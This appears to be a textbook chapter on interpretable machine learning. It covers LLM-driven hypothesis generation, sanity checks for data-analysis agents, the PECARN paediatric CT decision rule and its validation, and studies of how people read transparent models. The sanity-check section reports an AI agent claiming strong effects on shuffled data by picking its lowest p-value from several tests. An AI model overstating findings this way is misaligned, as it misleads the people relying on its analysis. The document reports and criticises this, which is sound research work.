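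D5 can show its proposer only a few texts in each prompt. HypotheSAEs, from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, avoids this limit by searching the whole dataset numerically before it uses a language model to write anything. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that turns each text's embedding into a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Each position in the list, called a neuron, tends to respond to one recognisable concept. The method has three steps:

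1. Train the autoencoder on the embeddings, without using the outcome.
2. Use the Lasso to pick the neurons that best predict the outcome.
3. Show GPT-4o texts to which a chosen neuron responds strongly and weakly, and ask for a statement that is true only of the first group. Repeat this three times and keep the statement that best separates the two groups in a further sample.

Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power the translation into words can lose. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let the gap be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the concept. Then

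```
gap for the statement ≥ gap for the neuron − (1 − min(precision, recall)) / s
```

Precision is the share of texts matching the statement that also activate the neuron, and recall is the share of texts activating the neuron that also match the statement. The last term, s, is the share of texts that don't activate the neuron or the share that don't match the statement, whichever is smaller. If the neuron's gap is 30 points, precision and recall are both 0.9, and the neuron and the statement each apply to a tenth of the texts, the loss is at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11 points, so the statement's gap is at least about 19 points.

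The team generated 20 statements each for datasets of headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches. On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 statements were significant at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. If there were no real effects, an average of about 0.15 statements would pass by chance. Three competing methods had 24, 23 and 20 significant statements. A run on the congressional speeches cost $1.29, compared with $69.92 for the most expensive competitor, even though that competitor used less than a fifth as many speeches.

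Some significant statements are too obvious to be useful. In the restaurant reviews, for example, "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" predicts a low rating. To check for new findings, Movva and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies of the same data. Of 100 statements about the speeches, 33 were significant, and 28 of those remained significant after the team accounted for 300 phrases from a well-known earlier analysis. All 15 significant statements about headlines added information to five statements from an earlier study that also used language models. These comparisons show that the new statements contain information the earlier results lacked, but not that experts would find them surprising.

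*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines a large number of concepts, learned by autoencoders from outside texts, with formal tests designed for many hypotheses. Chance patterns in the study's own data therefore cannot influence which concepts the autoencoders learn, but the analyst still has to correct for the number tested.

### Agents that propose and test

The newest systems repeat the cycle without a person. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, describe ExperiGen, in which one agent proposes a hypothesis and another writes code to test it. The first agent then uses the result to refine the hypothesis, for example by accounting for another feature, and the process repeats for up to T rounds. ExperiGen accepts a hypothesis only if its p-value is below the usual threshold divided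 by T.

This rule corrects for testing several refinements of one idea, but not for testing many separate ideas. At the 5 per cent level, testing forty unrelated ideas with no real effect could still produce about two false findings. Sengupta and colleagues report that data scientists who reviewed the results found fewer than 5 per cent to be false, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for earlier methods. Professors rated 88 per cent of 25 hypotheses about online persuasion as moderately or strongly novel, and considered 70 per cent worth pursuing.

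*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding unexpected behaviours of AI models. It notes that the five existing approaches it compares, including one with an investigating agent, do no statistical testing. Its own methods use e-values, which are running scores for evidence. If there is no effect, an e-value averages at most 1 and reaches 20 no more than 5 per cent of the time, even if the tester checks it after every new result. In one version, the component that chooses what to test next is given only which of three ranges each hypothesis is in, not the model's outputs, so that chance details in the outputs don't shape later tests.

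### Sanity checks for data-analysis agents

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, including Yu and Singh, 2026) proposes two checks on an agent that answers a yes/no question about a dataset with a score from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). The analyst runs the agent many times on the real data and many times on a copy with each column shuffled separately to destroy every relationship between columns.

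Each run also includes a small change that should not affect a competent analyst. The program might add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with codes, swap the names, or tell the agent beforehand that the answer is surely yes or surely no. The Yes check passes if the average score on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check measures how much the two sets of scores overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions), and passes if the value is below 0.2.

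The team ran an OpenAI Codex agent with GPT-5.2-Codex 200 times on each of eleven datasets from BLADE, the benchmark on which the evolved models had raised agents' scores. These are six of the results:

| Question | Average score, real data | Average score, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | both |
| Do footballers with darker skin get more red cards? | 64 | 23 | 0.05 | both |
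| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | Yes only |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | neither |
| Does children's reliance on social cues vary by culture and age? | 34 | 32 | 0.84 | neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, five passed neither, and the school data passed only the Yes check. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" is not well supported for six of the eleven. In five of those six, though, the agent's average answer was "no", so it usually did not claim an effect. Relying on one run is risky because every dataset had at least one run that produced a "yes".

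On shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship because it misunderstood statistical significance, or because it ran several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value, which is the multiple-testing problem within a single analysis. A second agent that reviewed the work was poor at estimating the work's reliability. It guessed how often a repeat would give a higher score, and its guesses had a rank correlation with the actual rate of 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

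Human analysts also vary in their conclusions. On the football data, 76 per cent of the 29 human analyses supported a "yes", as did 86 per cent of the agent's.

The checks cannot detect a chance pattern in the data. All the runs on real data use the same cases, so if 300 patients show a misleading pattern, the agent may find it every time and pass both checks. The Yes check's p-value also describes the agent's answers, not the evidence about patients, so more runs can make it smaller without any new patients. A clinic needs the hold-out test as well. Rewolinski and colleagues tested one main agent, so other agents could do better or worse, and they used published datasets that the agent may have seen in training.

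### From a statement to a feature

A statement that passes testing can become a question feature. The clinic adds the answers to "Does the patient mention shift work?" as a new column in its additive model and refits the model. To avoid using a language model at prediction time, it can instead write a text pattern that matches phrases such as "night shift" and "on lates", and measure how much accuracy this loses.

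The clinic still has to check that the feature improves predictions, because a statistically significant feature may not. In the congressional data, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" was significant alongside the other 19 statements, but its AUC on its own was 0.50, no better than guessing. All 20 statements together reached 0.70. A statement that passes the tests may also duplicate a column the model already has.

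Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, build the model and write its statements together. Their method first fits a direction in the embedding space for each planned feature, then asks a language model what the texts furthest along it have in common. It then finds the least useful statement and tries to replace it with a better one. The finished classifier is a linear model on yes/no answers about the statements. The team also used the method to sort encyclopedia entries into groups with known topics. It recovered "film" exactly, but in place of "artist" it produced the broader "music", which matched the true group poorly (F1 of 0.37).

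### What a surviving statement cannot establish

A statement can pass every test on held-out data without explaining what causes the pattern. When D5 compared descriptions of happy moments, women mentioned children or family more often than men did. Zhong and colleagues warn that this does not necessarily mean family matters more to women, because women might mention people of all kinds more often.

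A third factor can also create an entire pattern. One of HypotheSAEs' strongest findings about the 2005–07 Congress was that Republicans more often say "I ask unanimous consent". Sengupta and colleagues show that the phrase is used more by whichever party holds the majority, and that the effect reverses in other sessions. Testing on held-out speeches from the same Congress could not reveal this, because the same party held the majority throughout. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts HypotheSAEs so that its selection step accounts for such factors when the researcher names them beforehand. The adaptation works only for factors that someone has thought of and recorded.

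Even data from experiments may not show which feature of a text affected the outcome. The headline data came from a website that randomly showed readers one of several headlines for the same article, so differences in clicks reflect the headlines. But a headline that mentions surprise may also be shorter or name a celebrity, and the website did not randomise those features separately.

Testing whether something is a cause requires changing it. Sengupta and colleagues tested hypotheses about online sign-up forms in an experiment with a large consumer brand and reported a 344 per cent effect, which is evidence that the changes worked for that company's form. The shift-work statement gives the clinic a good reason to phone certain patients. But to find out whether evening appointments would help shift workers attend, the clinic would have to offer them to a randomly chosen half of those patients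 and compare attendance in the two halves.

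## Building and stress-testing a decision rule for injured children

Doctors in emergency departments use short rules for some decisions in which an error can kill. One well-documented example is the decision whether to order a computed tomography (CT) scan, which shows torn organs and internal bleeding, for a child who has taken a blow to the abdomen in a car crash or a fall. Bleeding in the abdomen is a leading cause of death among injured children. The fear of missing it has led to excessive use of CT, according to *Abdominal ultrasound (FAST) in hemodynamically stable children with blunt abdominal trauma*, the protocol of an ultrasound trial. The scans use ionising radiation, which slightly raises the risk of cancer, particularly in small children, according to *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, a summary from NICHD, the US institute for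 child health research.

Missing an injury is much worse than doing a needless scan, so the people who build such rules usually require a sensitivity close to 100 per cent and then look for the rule with the highest specificity, which spares the most uninjured children a scan. They don't simply maximise the share of correct predictions. Fewer than 2 per cent of these children need treatment for an abdominal injury, so a rule that never recommended a scan would be right more than 98 per cent of the time.

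### The rule that PECARN built

The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) is a group of US emergency departments that collect data together. Between 2007 and 2010, doctors at 20 of them filled in a standard form for each of 12,044 children with blunt injuries to the torso. The outcome to predict was an abdominal injury that needed acute intervention, such as surgery, a blood transfusion or a procedure to block a bleeding vessel. Of all the children, 761 had an abdominal injury, and 203 (1.7 per cent) had one that needed acute intervention.

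In 2013 PECARN published a rule list with seven steps, which it had grown with CART:

```
IF      abdominal wall trauma or seat belt sign  THEN not very low risk
ELSE IF Glasgow Coma Scale score below 14        THEN not very low risk
ELSE IF abdominal tenderness                     THEN not very low risk
ELSE IF chest wall trauma                        THEN not very low risk
ELSE IF abdominal pain                           THEN not very low risk
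ELSE IF decreased breath sounds                  THEN not very low risk
ELSE IF vomiting                                 THEN not very low risk
ELSE    very low risk
```

The seat belt sign is a bruise or graze where the belt crossed the body, and the Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness from 3 to 15. The list runs from highest risk to lowest, but the order doesn't change the answer because any one finding flags the child. On PECARN's own data, the rule flagged 197 of the 203 injured children and cleared 42.5 per cent of the others, about 5,030 children. It missed six injured children, about one in 840 of those it cleared.

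The rule flags about 7,000 of the 12,044 children, whereas the doctors scanned 5,179, so a hospital that scanned every flagged child would do more scans than before. The rule can reduce scanning only among the children it clears. For the flagged children, doctors have to decide by other means, such as observation or ultrasound, whether a scan is needed.

### Changing the choices behind the rule

In *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022) checked whether the rule depended on choices that PECARN could reasonably have made differently. They used a framework from Bin Yu's group called PCS, for predictability, computability and stability. Under PCS, analysts repeat an analysis with other defensible data treatments and methods, and trust only the conclusions that still hold. The team hoped to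 find weak rules before anybody paid for a large validation study.

The researchers repeated PECARN's procedure and got the same seven predictors. Then they fitted other kinds of rule to 7,985 of the children, 133 of them injured, and tested them on the remaining 4,059, of whom 70 were injured. They kept every rule under ten steps so that a doctor could apply it at the bedside. Results changed little when they treated the coma score as a number, tried different cut-offs for it, or refitted each model to see whether its random steps mattered. The comparison leaves out logistic regression and optimal trees because they did poorly, and FIGS because it learned exactly the same rules as CART.

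The team ranked the rules by giving sensitivity five times the weight of specificity. In PECARN's data, one percentage point of sensitivity represents two injured children, and five points of specificity represent 592 uninjured children. A rule that finds one more injured child can therefore flag about 290 more uninjured children without ranking lower.

| Rule | Sensitivity, fitting part | Sensitivity, test part | Specificity, test part |
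|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN rule | 98% | 94% | 41% |
| RuleFit | 95% | 97% | 33% |
| CART rule list | 94% | 91% | 28% |
| Bayesian rule list | 89% | 90% | 58% |
| CART tree | 95% | 84% | 56% |
| Iterative random forest | 98% | 71% | 68% |

The last two rules clearly overfitted. The smaller differences mean less, since the gap between 94 and 91 per cent of 70 injured children is two children. The PECARN rule also had an advantage, because the network had chosen its predictors using all 12,044 children, including those in the test set.

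Kornblith and colleagues then measured how much each predictor mattered across the different rules by shuffling one predictor's values at a time and recording how much a rule's error rose. Three predictors recurred most often and had the largest effects: abdominal wall trauma or seat belt sign, a coma score below 14, and abdominal tenderness. These are the first three items on PECARN's list.

### A three-step rule inside and outside PECARN

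The team tested both the full rule and these three predictors alone on data from the Pediatric Surgical Research Collaborative (PedSRC), which covers 2,188 children at 14 trauma centres outside PECARN. These children were somewhat more seriously hurt than those in PECARN, and more of them had been in motor vehicle collisions (nearly half, compared with about a third). Of all 2,188 children, 62 (2.8 per cent) needed intervention. The intervals below were calculated from the counts using the exact binomial method.

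| Rule and data | Injured children found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven predictors, PECARN | 197 of 203 | 97.0% | 93.7 to 98.9% |
| Three predictors, PECARN | 186 of 203 | 91.6% | 86.9 to 95.0% |
| Seven predictors, PedSRC | 60 of 62 | 96.8% | 88.8 to 99.6% |
| Three predictors, PedSRC | 60 of 62 | 96.8% | 88.8 to 99.6% |

Specificity is much easier to measure because so many children are uninjured. The full rule's specificity was 42.5 per cent in PECARN (41.6 to 43.4) and 44.0 per cent in PedSRC (41.9 to 46.1).

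The last four predictors identified 11 additional injured children in PECARN but none in PedSRC. Kornblith and colleagues consider the short rule's sensitivity in PECARN unacceptably low and recommend the original rule for further validation. If the four predictors were as useful in PedSRC as in PECARN, they would be expected to identify three or four more injured children there, with only about a 3 per cent chance of identifying none. The two groups of children may therefore differ in some way that affects how well the rule works.

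The paper's abstract reports a specificity of 44 per cent in PedSRC for both the short rule and the full one. The two could match only if the last four predictors never flagged an uninjured child by themselves, but the paper says elsewhere that these predictors substantially reduce specificity. The short rule's true specificity is probably higher.

Checking stability is of limited use here because a predictor that identifies only a few injured children will look unimportant in most analyses, even though finding those last few raises sensitivity from 92 to 97 per cent. The check was better at identifying bad rules. The CART tree and the random forest, which lost the most accuracy between the two parts of PECARN's data, also did badly in PedSRC.

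### What sixty injured children can show

Suppose a validation study includes 60 injured children and the rule finds them all. If the rule's true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)⁶⁰. With m at 5 per cent the chance is still 4.6 per cent, so a perfect score on 60 children can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 5 per cent. In general, the upper 95 per cent bound after n injured children and no misses is

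```
m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),   which is roughly 3/n
```

The next table assumes that 1.7 per cent of the children are injured, as in PECARN.

| Injured children, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Children to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,200 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 3,500 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 8,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 17,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 58,800 |

These are one-sided bounds. The ordinary two-sided interval is wider and gives 6.0 per cent for 60 children.

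Studies often report the negative predictive value, the share of cleared children who are uninjured. This is almost always close to 100 per cent when injuries are rare. Even if a doctor cleared children by tossing a coin, 98.3 per cent of those cleared would be uninjured. The figure is still useful to the parent of a cleared child. With a miss rate of 5 per cent and a specificity of 44 per cent, about one cleared child in 500 would have an injury that needs intervention.

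### G-FIGS and the two age groups

A baby can't say where it hurts, so emergency rules often treat children under two separately. Fitting a separate model to each group leaves very little data for the younger one. PECARN's abdominal data include 1,167 children under two, and if injuries are as common among them as among older children, only about 20 were injured. Tan and colleagues developed G-FIGS to let the two models share data:

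1. Fit a logistic regression or a set of boosted trees that predicts, from everything except age, how likely each child is to be under two.
2. Fit FIGS, the method that adds up small trees, to all the children, using these probabilities as weights. This gives the model for children under two.
3. Fit FIGS again with the probabilities of being two or older as weights. This gives the model for the older children.

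For example, a three-year-old whose form mentions no pain or headache might be given a 0.4 probability of being under two, and would then count as 0.4 of a case in the younger model and 0.6 in the older one. A teenager who fell off a bicycle would count for almost nothing in the younger model. The weights depend on how closely a child resembles a group, so a baby with an unusual form also counts for less than one case in the younger model.

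The team applied G-FIGS to three PECARN datasets, the abdominal data and two others. One covered 42,428 children with head injuries, 376 of whom had a traumatic brain injury that met the study's definition. The other covered 3,313 children examined for injuries to the cervical spine (the neck), 540 of whom had one. The team gave children with the injury in question extra weight, for example 60 to 1 in the abdominal data, so a doctor can't read the trees' scores as the chance of an injury.

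These are the average specificities over ten random divisions of the data, at four minimum levels of sensitivity:

| Injury | Method | 92% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | CART | 11.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| | FIGS | 32.1 | 13.7 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| | G-FIGS | 29.7 | 18.8 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Brain | CART | 20.9 | 14.8 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| | FIGS | 23.8 | 18.2 | 12.1 | 0.4 |
| | G-FIGS | 42.0 | 23.0 | 14.7 | 6.4 |
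| Cervical spine | CART | 38.6 | 13.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| | FIGS | 39.1 | 33.8 | 24.2 | 16.7 |
| | G-FIGS | 42.2 | 36.2 | 28.4 | 15.7 |

G-FIGS beat CART at every level for all three injuries. For the cervical spine, plain FIGS did nearly as well, so most of the improvement there comes from adding trees together. The brain and abdominal results are uncertain, with standard errors of up to 8 points for G-FIGS.

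The averages also combine age groups with different results. For abdominal injuries in children under two, G-FIGS had a specificity of 24.3 per cent, compared with 29.6 for CART and 39.4 for plain FIGS. Sharing data in this way improved the results for older children but apparently not for younger ones, for whom there is less data.

For abdominal injuries in children of all ages, none of the three methods reached a specificity of 12 per cent at 96 per cent sensitivity, whereas the PECARN rule had 44 per cent in PedSRC at a similar sensitivity. One reason is that the test sets are small. A fifth of the abdominal data contains about 41 injured children, so a sensitivity of 98 per cent allows no misses. If one injured child in a test set looks healthy on the form, the threshold has to drop until the model flags nearly every child. The comparison doesn't include the PECARN rule, so it shows that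 G-FIGS improves on other automatic methods but not that hospitals should replace their current rule. Tan and colleagues say their models need external validation before use.

### What the trees say clinically

The cervical spine model for children under two has three trees. One tests for signs and symptoms, such as altered mental status or a twisted neck, another covers how the injury happened and how the child reached hospital, and the third covers other serious injuries. The model for older children also uses neck pain and head pain, which a child has to report. The abdominal model uses tenderness for the younger group and pain for the older one. A doctor can follow these distinctions, and they agree with medical knowledge.

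The second tree in the younger group's cervical spine model unexpectedly lowers the predicted risk for children who arrived by ambulance or whose head took a force along the spine. Tan and colleagues note that adding this tree raised specificity by 8.7 points and lowered sensitivity by only 0.4 points. But 16 per cent of the children in this dataset had a cervical spine injury, so it is probably not a representative sample of children who come to hospital after accidents. If the researchers who collected it chose uninjured children partly by how they arrived, arriving by ambulance could look protective for that reason alone. Like the asthma term in the pneumonia model, this split needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

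The team also tested whether errors in the data would change which features the cervical spine model used. They swapped a random 1, 2.5 or 5 per cent of the outcome labels, refitted the model, and divided the number of features that both versions used by the number that at least one used. A score of 1 means that both versions used the same features.

| Labels swapped | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
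| Model for children under two | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Model for older children | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Tan and colleagues call the model stable, which is fair for the younger group. For the older group, a score of 0.64 would mean, for example, that two models with nine features each share seven. The cervical spine data are the easiest test of the three because they have the most injured children. Swapping 1 per cent of the labels in the abdominal data would add about 118 false injuries to 203 real ones.

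### Validation after 2024

The largest test of the original rules is *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children* (Holmes, Yen and colleagues, 2024). Between 2016 and 2021, doctors at six emergency departments in California and Texas examined children and recorded the rule's predictors before seeing any scan results. The study also tested PECARN's head injury rules, one for children under two and one for older children. The specificities below are the share of all enrolled uninjured children whom each rule cleared.

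| Rule | Children | Injured children found | Sensitivity, 95% interval | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 7,542 | 145 of 145 | 98.0 to 100% | 47% |
| Head, under two | 5,647 | 42 of 42 | 93.1 to 100% | 52% |
| Head, two and older | 14,352 | 168 of 170 | 95.8 to 99.9% | 42% |

The head rule missed two children, who stayed in hospital for observation and did not need brain surgery. The evidence for the abdominal rule is strong, since its true miss rate is unlikely to be above about 2 per cent. The evidence for babies with head injuries is weaker, and the miss rate for them could be nearly 7 per cent.

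The abdominal rule cleared 3,488 of the roughly 7,400 children who had no serious injury and flagged the rest, more than half. NICHD describes the rule as having identified 100 per cent of the 3,488 children without serious injuries, but that number includes only the children the rule cleared.

Holmes and colleagues conclude that the rules are a safe way to reduce inappropriate scans. The study measured the rules' accuracy, but doctors made every decision about scanning, so it does not show how many scans the rules would prevent. Two of the team, James Holmes and Nathan Kuppermann, also helped build the rules and co-authored Kornblith's study. Tests by other groups are therefore valuable, but they are much smaller.

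*Validation of PECARN as a clinical decision rule for CT imaging* (Tsang, Fung and colleagues, 2026) applied the abdominal rule to the records of 483 children at a Hong Kong trauma centre. The rule found all 13 injured children, though the confidence interval for its sensitivity starts at 60.7 per cent. The reported specificity was 97.2 per cent, more than twice what PECARN reported. Tsang and colleagues suspect it was high because doctors had not written down minor signs, so the rule did not flag some children it would have flagged in person.

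Of the 38 children the rule flagged, 13 never had an abdominal scan. The reported specificity of 97.2 per cent matches a calculation that leaves them out (420 cleared out of 432). All 13 went home without trouble, and counting them as false alarms lowers the specificity to 94.4 per cent. The paper's list of the seven predictors also omits abdominal tenderness, one of the three that contribute most.

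### Reading the notes with a language model

A language model could take a rule's inputs from the notes that doctors already write. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, tried a related approach for brain injuries. Their system, HACHI, fits a linear model to five features, each a question that a language model proposes and answers. After each round, a team of one emergency paediatrician and four data specialists reviewed the result and changed the instructions.

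The first model had an AUC of 0.92, partly inflated by flawed questions and data. One question was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually know only after a scan. Many children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another question was whether the note mentioned the coma score at all, which reflects the writer's habits more than the child's condition. The team removed children with earlier scan results and reworded the questions. In the next model, a normal coma score in a child of two or older raised the predicted risk, so the team required each weight to have the sign that the language model expected on medical grounds.

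The third model still had an overall AUC of 0.90, but its AUC was 0.93 at the Oakland campus and 0.71 at Mission Bay. Three-quarters of the children came from Oakland, a trauma referral centre that sees more serious cases. Loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children well there but not at Mission Bay. Giving the two campuses equal weight raised Mission Bay's AUC to 0.80 without lowering Oakland's.

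Feng and colleagues also had PECARN's predictors extracted from the same notes, and these reached an AUC of 0.75. This does not show that the PECARN rule is worse at the bedside. Its builders designed it for high sensitivity and for signs that a doctor checks in person, and the outcome here was a diagnosis code instead of an injury needing intervention. HACHI also had higher specificity at equal sensitivity, but the PECARN rule was at the same disadvantage there because its predictors again came from notes. The team revised HACHI after seeing its results and reports no final test on a later group of head-injury patients, although it does report one for its other example, kidney injury after surgery.

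Another option is to let a language model make the decision. *Large Language Model Decision Support for Cranial CT in Pediatric Head Trauma* (Cesur, Halici and Kurtoglu, 2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the recorded findings for 819 children at a Turkish hospital and asked only whether each needed a head scan. Of these children, 143 later had surgery, intensive care or another serious outcome.

| | ChatGPT 5.2 | PECARN head rule |
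|---|---|---|
| Children with serious outcomes found | 130 of 143 (90.9%) | 132 of 143 (92.3%) |
| Specificity | 40.8% | 17.6% |

ChatGPT would have spared about 157 more children a scan and missed two more serious cases. Neither sensitivity is high enough for this decision. The PECARN rule's sensitivity is much lower than in the 2024 study, probably because the outcome included every admission to intensive care and the researchers reconstructed the rule from records. The study also excludes the 647 children whom doctors chose not to scan, for whom the decision was perhaps easiest.

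The 13 cases that ChatGPT missed include two children with a skull fracture that the doctor could feel and three with a coma score below 14. If a rule made such mistakes, a hospital could correct it by adding a line. ChatGPT gave only a yes or no, so there was no threshold to lower. Cesur and colleagues also did not check whether it would give the same answers twice.

*CDR-Agent* (2025) proposes using language-model agents to select a suitable decision rule and apply it. The rule stays readable, but its answer is only as good as the inputs the agents supply.

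### How a validated rule can fail

Some predictors depend on who examines the child. PECARN used only signs on which two examiners agreed at least moderately. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and required the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 0.4. This still allows a good deal of disagreement. Doctors have to judge abdominal tenderness, one of the three predictors that contribute most to the rule, by pressing on the abdomen of a child who may be frightened or barely conscious.

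Missing entries can be dangerous because they are often treated as "no". Kornblith and colleagues replaced missing values with the median, which for a yes/no sign is the more common answer. For the head and neck data, Tan and colleagues followed clinical advice and treated a missing entry for loss of consciousness as "yes", since nobody may have seen it happen, but a missing entry for paralysis as "no". The prompts in *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* instruct the model to answer "no" if the report does not mention nausea. With that convention, the PECARN rule would clear a child whose doctor wrote almost nothing. In PECARN's data, the entry for abdominal pain was missing for 15 per cent of children. It is safer for the software to ask the doctor for any missing predictor before it clears a child.

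The outcome labels depend partly on which children doctors scanned, because an unscanned child whose injury heals unnoticed counts as uninjured. PECARN reduced this problem by counting only injuries that needed intervention, since a child who is bleeding seriously will usually come back. But the child may go to another hospital, and PedSRC followed up patients only through medical records. If doctors rarely scan children without obvious signs, the data will also contain few of the injuries that the rule misses, so the rule's sensitivity will look too high.

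Hospitals also differ in how they treat children. The abdominal outcome includes blood transfusions, and the head outcome includes staying two nights in hospital with symptoms and an injury visible on CT. A hospital that transfuses or admits children more readily will record more injuries in identical patients, so the rule's sensitivity can change even when its predictions stay the same. The head rule's specificity also varies. For children under two, *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* lists it as 53.7 per cent in PECARN's own validation and 43.2 per cent in a later study at one American and one Italian department.

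Finally, a rule may not apply to the child a doctor is treating. Holmes and colleagues excluded children with strong signs of abuse, children who arrived more than a day after the injury, and those who had been scanned before a transfer. According to the study's protocol, *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, all six sites were specialised paediatric departments that see many injured children. A small general hospital that adopts the rule will see too few serious injuries to measure its sensitivity. It can still count how many children the rule flags. A share far from PECARN's 58 per cent, such as Hong Kong's 8 per cent, would suggest that the hospital's staff record the signs differently or that its patients are different.

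## Testing whether people can use a transparent model

Even an accurate rule like PECARN's may not improve doctors' decisions. A readable model is useful only if its readers can work out what it will predict, notice when it is wrong, and make better decisions with it. Researchers have to measure these three abilities separately, because readers can be good at one and poor at another.

### Apartment prices and a visible formula

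*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices. In the first, 1,250 people estimated prices in New York. One group worked without a model. The other four saw a linear model's price for each apartment. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The two models gave the same rounded prices for all but one of the apartments, so differences among these four groups came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

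After ten practice apartments, the participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced them far too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's output, and people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. But people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output, although everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who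 could not.

The group without a model made the largest errors on ordinary apartments but did better than the other groups on the unusual ones. A study without such a group would have shown neither the benefit nor the harm of having a model.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did a visible formula make people worse at correcting the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, on the more unusual apartment |
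| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes, on the more unusual apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw any model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and the warning's effect fits this explanation. Guessing the model's output first may also have anchored people on a high price, but this cannot be the whole cause, because the gap appeared in the fourth experiment without that step.

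The visible formula helped the researchers themselves see that extra bathrooms would make the model's predictions inaccurate. But these experiments tested only how people consult a model during a decision, not how they review one before anyone uses it.

### Data scientists as reviewers

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked eleven data scientists to review a model that predicts income. Six received InterpretML's plots of an additive model, and five received SHAP explanations of a LightGBM model. The researchers had planted four faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at 38.

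Only four of the eleven noticed the spike. Across all four faults, participants found 11 of a possible 44. One participant wrote about the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw plots with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This lowered their confidence in the model but made no significant difference to how ready they thought it was for use. Overall, only about a third gave the model a neutral or low rating for readiness. When asked what the score axis on a single feature's plot meant, 1.9 per cent answered accurately and nearly half showed no understanding of it.

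The additive plots did better than SHAP in some respects. People read them more accurately and with less effort, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were scrambled. Caruana and Nori worked on both the EBM and this study, so the comparison is not independent. No group looked at the data without either tool, so the study doesn't show whether the plots helped people find faults.

### Doctors

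Doctors might do better because they can compare a model with what they know about patients. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020), twelve hospital doctors looked at eight plots from an additive model of deaths in intensive care. Half the plots agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it. The doctors correctly judged 83 per cent of yes/no statements about the plots. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so if they guessed whenever they were unsure, they knew about two-thirds of the answers. They typically said they were "certain" that they understood.

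The doctors agreed barely more than chance would predict about which plots should stay in the model, with a score of 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues think that some doctors kept only the curves that matched their knowledge, while others kept most of them and planned to treat the predictions with caution. If a hospital asks one doctor to correct an additive model, the result may therefore depend on which doctor it asks, as well as on the fitting method, which also changes the curves.

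Other studies have measured decisions, but they gave doctors explanations or predictions rather than a model to read in full. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists who received explained predictions had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8 per cent, against 79.1 per cent for those who received unexplained ones. Both groups found 90.4 per cent of the disease, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. Radiologists who received explanations also followed correct advice more often, 82.1 per cent of the time against 72.4.

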